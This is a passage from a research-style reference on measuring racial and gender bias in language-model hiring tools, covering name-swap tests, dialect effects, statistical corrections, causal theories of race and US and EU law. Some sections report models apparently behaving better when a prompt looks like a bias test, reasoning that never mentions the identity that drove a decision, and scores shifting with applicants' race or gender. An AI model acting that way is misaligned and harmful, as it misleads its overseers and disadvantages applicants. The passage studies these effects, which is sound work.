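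However, a cue can change a model's answer even when the model doesn't identify anyone's race. OLMo 2, a small open model, never classified a user as Black on the basis of African American Vernacular English, yet it had the largest gaps of the three models between answers to questions in that dialect and in standard English. It was presumably responding to the wording.

Tonneau and colleagues also used dialect, past conversations and explicit statements of race as cues. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. A test that uses only names may therefore find a gap in the opposite direction from a test that conveys race in another way.

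### Knowing what a surname suggests without using it

A model may also detect a cue without its output changing. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with ten Chilean surnames associated with Santiago's elite, ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare surnames controlled for the possibility that models respond to a name's rarity rather than its status.

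Eight models did two kinds of task. In the first, they saw only a name and had to divide 100 points of probability among possible universities or types of school, ordered by status. In the second, they scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The 192 applicant profiles each had four kinds of relevant evidence and appeared in three versions, with an elite surname, a common surname or no name. The table gives the elite surnames' lead over the common ones.

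| Model | Lead in high-status probability (points) | Lead in decision score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 |

Gemini strongly associated elite surnames with prestigious schools but gave applicants the same scores regardless of surname. For five of the models, equivalence tests showed that the effect on decisions was smaller than 0.10 standard deviations. The two GPT models' estimates were too imprecise to show this, and Llama slightly favoured elite surnames (p = .040). Rarity can't explain the associations, because all eight models also gave elite surnames a higher probability of high status than rare surnames.

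Abdullah X concludes that a strong association doesn't reliably predict biased decisions. Across the eight models, the strength of the association correlated at 0.20 with the effect on decisions, measured here in raw score points rather than the standard deviations shown above. With only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant, so this figure is nearly uninformative. The near-zero effects on decisions are better evidence, but they come from tidy profiles in which the relevant facts are easy to find, and a rambling interview may leave more room for a surname to matter. In a version without explicit weights for the four kinds of evidence, no effect of elite surnames was significant after correction either. The project skipped its planned checks on repeated runs because it had spent $7.10 and its rules allowed them only up to $6.75.

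*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* by Fuentes and Mueller (2026) gives a reason not to take equal answers as proof that a model is neutral. They examined the internal activity of several open-weight models and found that gender, race and socioeconomic status changed how competent a model represented someone as being, even where its answers showed no gap. Artificially changing this representation changed the answers, including in a hiring task. A different task might therefore reveal a bias that didn't appear in the first, though the experiment doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary use.

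### A new name on someone else's story

In a transcript, the new name also has to fit what the speaker says. The phrase "since two years" clashes slightly with the name Oliver Bennett, and a real interview may contain many such clashes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which nine open-weight models could tell applicants' demographic identity from the prose of résumés that contained no identifying details. Models may therefore still infer the original speaker's identity after the name is changed. The two cues could partly cancel out, making the name's effect look too small, or the model could mark the applicant down because the story seems odd.

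Swapping names in both directions helps to measure such a penalty. Suppose that A's names raise a text's score by *e* points more than B's, and that any name from the wrong group lowers the score by *m* points. A's names then lead by *e* + *m* in A's texts, where B's names clash, and by *e* − *m* in B's texts, where A's names clash. The leads of 0.20 and 0.05 in the invented table near the beginning of this reference would give *e* = 0.125 and *m* = 0.075. But the same leads could arise because names matter more in stronger interviews, so the comparison needs texts of similar quality from both groups.

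Such a penalty could look like a preference for women. Two-thirds of the Texas applicants were women, so if the edited texts kept traces of gender, men's names would have clashed with about two-thirds of the texts and women's names with about one-third. If each clash lowered the score by 0.18 points, women's names would score 0.06 points higher on average even if the model had no gender preference. A 0.18-point penalty seems large for such a subtle clash, and the racial results are evidence against a large penalty. At most 6% of the Texas applicants were Asian, so Asian names nearly always clashed with the text, yet they generally scored higher than White names. Comparing the gender effect in men's and women's transcripts would test for the penalty more directly.

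Rao and colleagues largely avoided this problem by putting only Indian names on Indian transcripts, although a South Indian name could still clash with a northern speaker's story. Other designs avoid the clash by leaving out the life story. The profiles in *AgentFairBench* contain no age, location, pronoun or revealing employer. A hiring practitioner rated their realism at 3.88 out of 5 on average but said that three profiles couldn't be judged without knowing how senior the job was.

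The cue can also look artificial. *HALF* (2025) added phrases such as "Arab female software engineer with…" to the start of anonymised résumés from a technology recruitment site. Few applicants introduce themselves like that, so a model may react to the odd phrasing or treat it as a hint about the test's purpose.

Adding any name, even an ordinary one, can change a score. In the Chilean study, Qwen 3.7 Max scored applicants lower when their profiles included a surname, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. If a researcher had compared only one group's surnames with anonymised profiles, the drop would have looked like a penalty for that group. Comparing two named versions avoids most of this error, provided the names are about equally familiar.

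### Equal averages and unequal spreads

Even a perfectly matched pair of applications can give a misleading result, as the economists Heckman and Siegelman pointed out in 1993. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) sets out their argument and proposes a remedy.

An application never describes everything that matters, so an employer has to guess at the rest. Suppose employers expect applicants' unseen quality to have the same average in two groups, but a standard deviation of 1 in group 1 and 1.5 in group 2. Suppose also that they call back anyone whose total quality exceeds a cutoff. If the applications are weak, only applicants with high unseen quality pass, and if they are strong, only applicants with very low unseen quality fail. Both kinds of applicant are more common in group 2.

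The table shows the callback rates, assuming that unseen quality follows a normal distribution. In the last column, employers also discriminate against group 2 by subtracting 0.3 points.

| Standard of the application | Group 1 | Group 2, no discrimination | Group 2, penalty of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point below the cutoff | 16% | 25% | 19% |
| At the cutoff | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| One point above the cutoff | 84% | 75% | 68% |

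If there were no penalty, a researcher who sent weak applications would report a 9-point preference for group 2, and one who sent strong applications would report a 9-point preference for group 1. With the penalty, weak applications still make group 2 look favoured.

Neumark's remedy is to send applications of more than one standard. It works as follows for the first two rows, comparing group 1 with the last column:

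1. Convert each callback rate to a position on the standard normal curve. Group 1's rates of 16% and 50% become −1.00 and 0. Group 2's rates of 19% and 42% become −0.87 and −0.20.
2. Compare how far one extra point of qualifications moves each group. It moves group 1 by 1.00 and group 2 by 0.67. The ratio, 1.5, is the ratio of the two standard deviations.
3. Multiply group 2's positions by 1.5 to put them on group 1's scale. They become −1.30 and −0.30.
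4. Subtract. Group 2 is 0.30 below group 1 at both standards, which is the penalty.

This assumes that employers use a cutoff, that unseen quality is normally distributed, and that an extra qualification is worth the same in both groups. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because employers could discriminate by giving Black applicants less credit for a degree. Researchers can partly check this assumption if a study varies several qualifications, because a difference in the spread of unseen quality should shrink the effect of every qualification by the same ratio.

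Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to the ten experiments on human decision-makers that had suitable data. The housing estimates were robust, but just over half of the job estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. An estimate can lose significance because the correction makes it less precise, so this doesn't show that half of the discrimination was illusory. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, better credentials helped Black-named applicants less, which would fit a larger spread among them. With callback rates below 11%, a larger spread should have raised their callbacks, so on this reading the published gap would be too small.

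If a language model marks each application by its best guess at the applicant's quality, two groups with the same expected average will get the same marks, even if quality varies more in one group. Neumark likewise notes that the problem of unequal spreads is simpler when the outcome is continuous, such as a quoted price. The researcher can also have the model score the same application under every name and at every level of qualifications, and see directly whether the name's effect changes sign.

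The objection is stronger for yes-or-no answers, such as those Gao and colleagues collected, because the model applies a hidden cutoff. A coarse scale from 1 to 5 may also hide cutoffs, for example if a model gives a 5 only to people who might be exceptional. Whether models make any allowance for spread is an open question. Where a service reports the probability of a "yes", researchers can at least use that instead of the answer.

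Employers still have to choose a passing mark, and which group has the advantage can depend on that mark, as it did when GPT-3.5 scored the real applicants in Texas. An employer therefore needs to know the gap between groups at the mark it will use.

### Adding the details of a real job

Many tests use a short, generic prompt, whereas real hiring involves a particular company with its own standards. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this matters. They gave models real IT résumés under names suggesting different races and genders, along with one of four instructions not to discriminate. With the generic prompt, the differences in interview rates between groups were close to zero. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept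 only the top 10% of candidates.

After the researchers added details of Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11, and the largest gap in any of the main results was 12. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting the phrases praising diversity from Meta's page made little difference. Asking for reasoning before the decision removed the gap, but adding the top-10% rule brought it back. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the candidate's apparent identity.

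The extra details may have made the models more biased, or they may have made an existing bias easier to see. If a Black name always raises the log-odds of an interview by 0.4, a model that accepts 97% of White-named candidates will accept 98% of Black-named ones, a gap of one point. If a stricter prompt lowers the rate for White names to 50%, the same shift produces a gap of ten points. Comparing log-odds between the two settings would help to distinguish these explanations, though an employer would see the larger gap in either case.

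Karvonen and Marks also removed the names from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Because colleges differ in more than race, the researchers tested whether race explained the preference. They compared a model's internal activity for Black and White identities in a separate set of texts, found the direction in which it differed, and shifted the activity on each résumé to the midpoint along that direction. This greatly reduced the preference for Howard and Morehouse, which suggests that the model was responding to race.

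Later results agree on the direction. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that 29 models favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones, but this is not a replication of the effect of adding realistic details. Vohra and Ravikiran used deliberately minimal prompts and found little difference. This fits the idea that simple tests understate the gaps, though their models were also newer.

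### When the prompt looks like a test

Realistic details may also matter because they make a test harder to recognise. Lukk had models divide $10,000 between people asking for help. When the appeals were identical except for names suggesting different races, the median model split the money equally every time. When the appeals also described different situations, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

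Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the obvious test and behaved better. But as Lukk acknowledges, an equal split is also the right answer to identical appeals. Vohra and Ravikiran found ties between résumés that differed only in a hobby, which supports this simpler explanation. The increase to $121 is also ambiguous, because that figure is the average size of the models' gaps, regardless of direction. If there were no true gap and each estimate had a standard error of $100, chance alone would make the average about $80. Equal splits don't include chance differences, so some increase was likely even if recognition had no effect.

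Measuring recognition is also difficult. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered multiple-choice answers instead of an open question, the share of disguised rankings that models called a test of fairness or bias rose from 2% to 70%. With the same choices, however, models also gave that answer for 74% of rankings in which race didn't vary, apparently because it was on the list.

*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* by Gao and Kreiss (2025) tested how prompt wording affects the pronouns that six open-weight models choose for people with features such as long hair or a moustache. The researchers either mentioned gender or left it out, and phrased the task as an instruction or as ordinary text. On average, these changes moved about half of the probability from one pronoun to another, generally towards "they" and away from "he". The models therefore responded strongly to prompt features that are typical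 of bias tests. However, asking for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a "word" also changes the question, so the shift may not come from recognising a test. A cleaner experiment would vary only whether the model is told that the request is part of a bias audit, keeping the applications and the question the same.

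## When a score difference is evidence of discrimination

A score difference can survive every check on names, wording and sample size and still not amount to discrimination. Getting from one to the other takes an argument such as this:

1. The two versions of the transcript differ only in the identity that the model perceives.
2. Identity is irrelevant to the task.
3. The scores differ reliably.
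4. The difference carries over to real use.
5. So the system treats people differently because of their identity.

Better names and larger samples can support the claims that only identity differs and that the score difference is reliable, but they can't show that identity is irrelevant or that the difference holds outside the test. The conclusion doesn't strictly need the claim that identity is irrelevant. The argument includes it because treating people differently is sometimes right, and only unjustified differences should be called discrimination.

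### When identity is informative

Some tasks require considering a person's identity. A doctor assessing abdominal pain needs to know the patient's sex, so a diagnosis that changes after a gender swap may be correct. Such cases are rare in hiring. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law on job discrimination, lets an employer require a particular sex where the work depends on it, as in casting an actress, but never a particular race.

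It is harder to decide what to say when identity helps to predict performance. Suppose that 70% of the variation in interview marks reflects real differences between applicants and the rest is noise. Suppose also that group A really is somewhat stronger on average, with a mean of 3.4 against 3.0 for group B. The most accurate estimate for one applicant is then

0.7 × the applicant's mark + 0.3 × the average of the applicant's group

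Two applicants who both got 3.5 would have estimates of 3.47 and 3.35. A model that predicted as accurately as possible would therefore score the same interview 0.12 points lower under B's names. Economists call this statistical discrimination.

American law generally forbids it anyway. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not make women pay more than men into a pension fund, even though women live longer on average. "Irrelevant" in the argument therefore expresses a moral and legal rule about which information an employer may use, as well as meaning "uninformative". Evidence that a model is accurate doesn't show that it complies with that rule.

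### From a test score to an employer's decision

Name tests usually measure a score or a recommendation, which can differ from what happens to a real applicant for several reasons. One is that real applicants' names are less distinctive than the invented names used in tests. If a distinctive name shifts the pass rate by 2 percentage points, but only a third of a group's members have such names and the rest are unaffected, the average shift for the group is about 0.7 points.

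The effect of a score difference also depends on how people use the score. Suppose 32% of women and 30% of men pass the screening. If recruiters interview a quarter of those who pass in each group, 8% of women and 7.5% of men get interviews. But if recruiters prefer men, the gap could close or reverse.

Discrimination can also move to a later stage. Facchini cites a 2021 study by Mejia and Parker of ride-sharing platforms that had changed what drivers could see when a passenger requested a ride. Earlier research had found that drivers discriminated when accepting requests. After the change, they no longer did so, but they discriminated when cancelling rides they had accepted. An employer who hides names from the model but shows them to recruiters could get a similar result.

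The system itself may differ from the one the researcher tested. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, describe four ways in which a biased system can pass:

- The test measures whether the model performs equally well for each group, but the model's output still leads an employer to select fewer Black and Hispanic candidates.
- The result depends heavily on how the tester searched for bias.
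- The test covers a single question and answer, whereas users hold longer conversations.
- A user changes a setting, such as how much randomness the model adds.

The paper uses the term "d-hacking" for deploying a system that looks fair in superficial tests but discriminates in practice, whether or not anyone intended this.

A test on a simplified prompt is good evidence that a name can affect a model's output. Learning whether it does so in a particular employer's system requires testing that system with its own instructions, settings and passing mark.

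### When the score doesn't change

It is even riskier to infer from an unchanged score that there is no discrimination. The test may have been too small, or the model may not have recognised the cue. Identity may also affect the score through something other than the name.

For this last reason, Gaebler and colleagues say that a name swap is typically a conservative measure of disparate impact. But it is conservative only if the other cues shift scores in the same direction as the name. In Törnberg's experiments, Black names slightly raised judgements of hireability, but African American Vernacular English lowered them about ten times as much. Testing names alone would suggest that the models favoured Black applicants, even though they heavily marked down those who used that dialect.

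A hypothetical applicant for a warehouse job speaks this dialect throughout the interview. The model scores the transcript 3.1 whether the name is DaShawn Washington or Greg Baker. When an editor puts the answers into standard grammar but keeps them just as informal, the score rises to 3.6, so the dialect lowers the score by half a point. Whether this is racial discrimination depends partly on what it means for race to cause an outcome, which scholars dispute.

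### Perceived race and parts of race

Researchers usually take a causal claim to be about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Race is hard to treat this way because nobody can change an applicant's race on the day of the interview, and an applicant who had been another race from birth might never have applied for the job.

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, treat the decision-maker's perception of race as the cause. An experimenter can change that perception by changing the applicant's name. Greiner explains in *Timing Is Everything* that the cause most naturally begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. The researcher can then hold constant what happened earlier, such as the applicant's schooling. This makes the employer responsible only for its own decision, not for any racism that shaped the applicant's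 life before it.

Whether the warehouse transcript shows racial discrimination depends on which race the model perceived. If the dialect led it to perceive the speaker as Black under both names, the swap didn't change perceived race, so the unchanged score isn't evidence of whether race mattered. If the model perceived Greg Baker as White and still gave 3.1, perceived race made no difference, and the penalty is for the dialect itself. On this account, that would not be discrimination because of race, even if nearly everyone it affected were Black. The account also assumes that it doesn't matter how the decision-maker comes to perceive someone's race, which is doubtful for language models because a name and a dialect can have quite different effects.

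Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements, some of which a researcher can vary, such as name, neighbourhood and dialect. On this view, the swap shows that one element has no effect, and the grammar edit shows that another lowers the score by half a point. Because dialect is an element of race, the penalty is an effect of race, whatever the model inferred about the speaker.

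This answer is clear, but it leaves unclear what belongs in the bundle. Night-shift work may also be more common in one racial group than another, yet few people would call a preference for experienced night-shift workers an effect of race.

### Can race or sex change while everything else stays the same?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that the whole approach misunderstands what groups are. Each arrow in a causal diagram stands for a separate mechanism, and they criticise the assumption, called modularity, that a researcher could alter one mechanism without disturbing the others.

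In the 1970s, Berkeley accepted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women, but within departments women did about as well as men or slightly better. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents this in a causal diagram with one arrow from sex to admission and another path that runs through the choice of department. To find the direct effect of sex, a researcher holds the department constant and imagines changing only the applicant's sex.

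Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the choice of department isn't just an effect of sex, because the idea that mathematics is for men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society. They compare this with being Catholic. Sunday Mass and belief in the Pope's infallibility are part of what Catholicism is, rather than causes or effects of it. One Catholic can stop going to Mass, but if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. It is therefore unclear what the effect of being Catholic "apart from" such practices could be.

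In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) applies a similar argument to race and to correspondence experiments. Suppose a Black and a White applicant both list a high-school diploma. American schools are so segregated and unequal that an employer may take the two diplomas to mean different things. The researcher could name a mostly White school for both applicants, or a racially mixed one, but either choice would suggest something else about them. So even applications that match word for word may not present two people who differ only in race.

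She still considers these experiments valuable. In her view, they reveal discrimination because people judge that the two applicants ought to get the same response, not because they isolate race. "Discrimination", like "cruelty", both describes an act and condemns it. An employer who rejects people with freckles is being irrational, but one who rejects Black people is acting on a category whose meaning comes from slavery and segregation, which is why the law treats the two differently.

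On this view, the dialect is part of what race means in America, and swapping the name leaves most of that in place. Whether the half-point penalty is discrimination depends on why people hear this grammar as unprofessional and whether a warehouse employer has any good reason to care about it. Many would conclude that it is discrimination, but people with different moral views can reach different verdicts from the same scores, and no further experiment would settle their disagreement.

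Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, accepts that race is socially constructed but denies that this rules out causal tests. An experimenter changes a signal of race, such as the name on a résumé. The name matters because it normally tracks the applicant's race, so the experimenter replaces it with one the applicant would plausibly have had as a member of another race. Similarly, nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher can change what the catalogue says about a painting and see whether the price moves. That tests the effect of authenticity, even though the value of authenticity is a social convention and a catalogue entry doesn't make a painting authentic.

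The method works best when there are few signals of identity. Weinberger describes a play that restaged the 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump with actors of the opposite gender copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male "Clinton" less than the original and asked why he smiled so much. Perhaps a fair test would have had him smile less. But once the experimenter starts adjusting gestures that people read differently in men and women, there is no obvious place to stop. It then becomes hard to distinguish how Clinton would have fared as a man from how the public treats male and female politicians in general.

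A transcript falls somewhere between a résumé and a live debate. For the warehouse job, Weinberger's approach suggests changing both the name and the dialect, because both signal race and neither is a qualification. The score would then rise by half a point, which would be evidence of discrimination. For a teaching job, someone must first decide whether standard grammar is a qualification. If it is, the experimenter leaves the grammar unchanged, and the score difference is zero.

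Weinberger is right that a social category can be open to causal tests. But the method relies on a judgement about which details an employer may legitimately consider, which is close to Kohler-Hausmann's point. The method also can't separate race from class, as Weinberger acknowledges. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann continue the argument against treating perceived race as a separate cause. They note that the argument also matters in court, because some Supreme Court justices define one kind of racial discrimination as an outcome that race caused.

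The accounts differ on whether the warehouse applicant suffered racial discrimination, but under all of them the unchanged score after the name swap is not enough to rule it out.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, which call for different evidence. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a rule that doesn't mention the characteristic but puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. Zollo and colleagues explain that an employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing a business need, but has to change it if a less discriminatory practice would serve the same need.

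A cue effect, meaning a score difference that appears when only the signals of identity change, is relevant to disparate treatment. Under Title VII, race or sex need only be a motivating factor in the decision, so even a small effect can matter when many legitimate factors also contributed. But disparate treatment usually requires intent, and a name test measures the software's behaviour rather than the employer's intent.

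Title VII applies whichever group the score difference favours. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than anyone else. An employer whose model adds points for women's or Black names may therefore face claims from men or White applicants.

A gap in selection rates between groups can be evidence of disparate impact. In the warehouse example, the dialect penalty could produce such a gap if many Black applicants spoke the penalised dialect. The employer would then have to show that standard grammar matters for picking stock, and an obvious alternative would be to remove polish from the scoring criteria.

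### Four million real applications

Experiments with invented names can't show how large such gaps are among real applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants using online games. They cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

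The pymetrics system, which is not a language model, has applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as planning, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then recommends or rejects applicants according to how they played. The model's inputs don't include names, so swapping names would have no effect.

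The researchers counted a position as having an adverse impact if a group's ratio fell below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. With all positions combined, the system recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest ratio was 0.90, well above the threshold.

Results for individual positions were different. After correction for multiple tests, about 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6%) had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and about 47 of 883 (5.3%) on Asian applicants. The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If both groups had been recommended for these positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

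An invented pair of jobs shows how combining them can hide a gap:

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 40 of 100 (40%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.50 |
| Finance job | 240 of 400 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 280 of 500 (56%) | 280 of 500 (56%) | 1.00 |

The gap in the finance job is 3.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it disappears in the total. At Berkeley, by contrast, there was a gap in the total but not within the departments.

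Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers, describes the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share of their applications. The share of applicants who applied to at least one affected position was 31%. The summary also says that these tools increase racial bias. The records can't establish that, because they don't show whom the same employers would have chosen without the tool.

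The records also don't show why the gaps arose. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the games predict performance at work. Some models may have picked up real differences in suitability, and others may have picked up irrelevant differences in how people play games. About 60% of applicants didn't report their race. The researchers expect this to make their counts too low, but people who report their race may also differ from those who don't.

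A name swap rules out the applicant's quality as an explanation for a score difference, but it doesn't show whether real applicants from different groups pass at different rates for a particular job. The swap can produce no score difference even when those rates are far apart.

Real records can also show how one person fared with several employers. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the system rejected 4% every time, a higher share than if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. The researchers suggest that employers' reliance on one vendor may cause this pattern, because they found no excess of repeated rejections in Kline and colleagues' experiment with large American companies.

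That comparison is weak because Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even entirely separate employers would tend to reject the same weak ones. A better comparison would follow real people who applied to employers using different vendors.

### What regulators measure

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, auditors compare the selection rates of racial and gender groups. If a tool gives scores, they compare the share of each group that scored above the median, which may be far from the employer's passing mark. They don't have to swap names or judge applicants' qualifications, so a tool that marked down Black names could look fair if the Black applicants had given better interviews.

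The city's guidance also appears to let a vendor combine data from many employers, which, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, can hide gaps in individual jobs. Gaebler and colleagues note that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and don't have to act on a disparity. Only nineteen audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months.

Federal policy has moved away from disparate impact. Zollo and colleagues wrote in December 2024, when President Biden was pushing agencies, through an executive order, to test AI systems for bias. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in April he signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Title VII has explicitly covered disparate impact since 1991, so applicants can still sue. Bommasani and colleagues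 (2026) describe the effect of Executive Order 14281 on future policy as unclear.

Private lawsuits may therefore matter more, and some target the companies that make the software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him by race, age and disability when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

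The European Union's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers must have these systems assessed and monitor them once they are on the market, and employers who use them also have duties. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so the date may have changed. Zollo and colleagues criticise the Act and similar frameworks for leaving the measures and test conditions undefined, which lets companies choose a test that complies with the rules but reveals little about discrimination.
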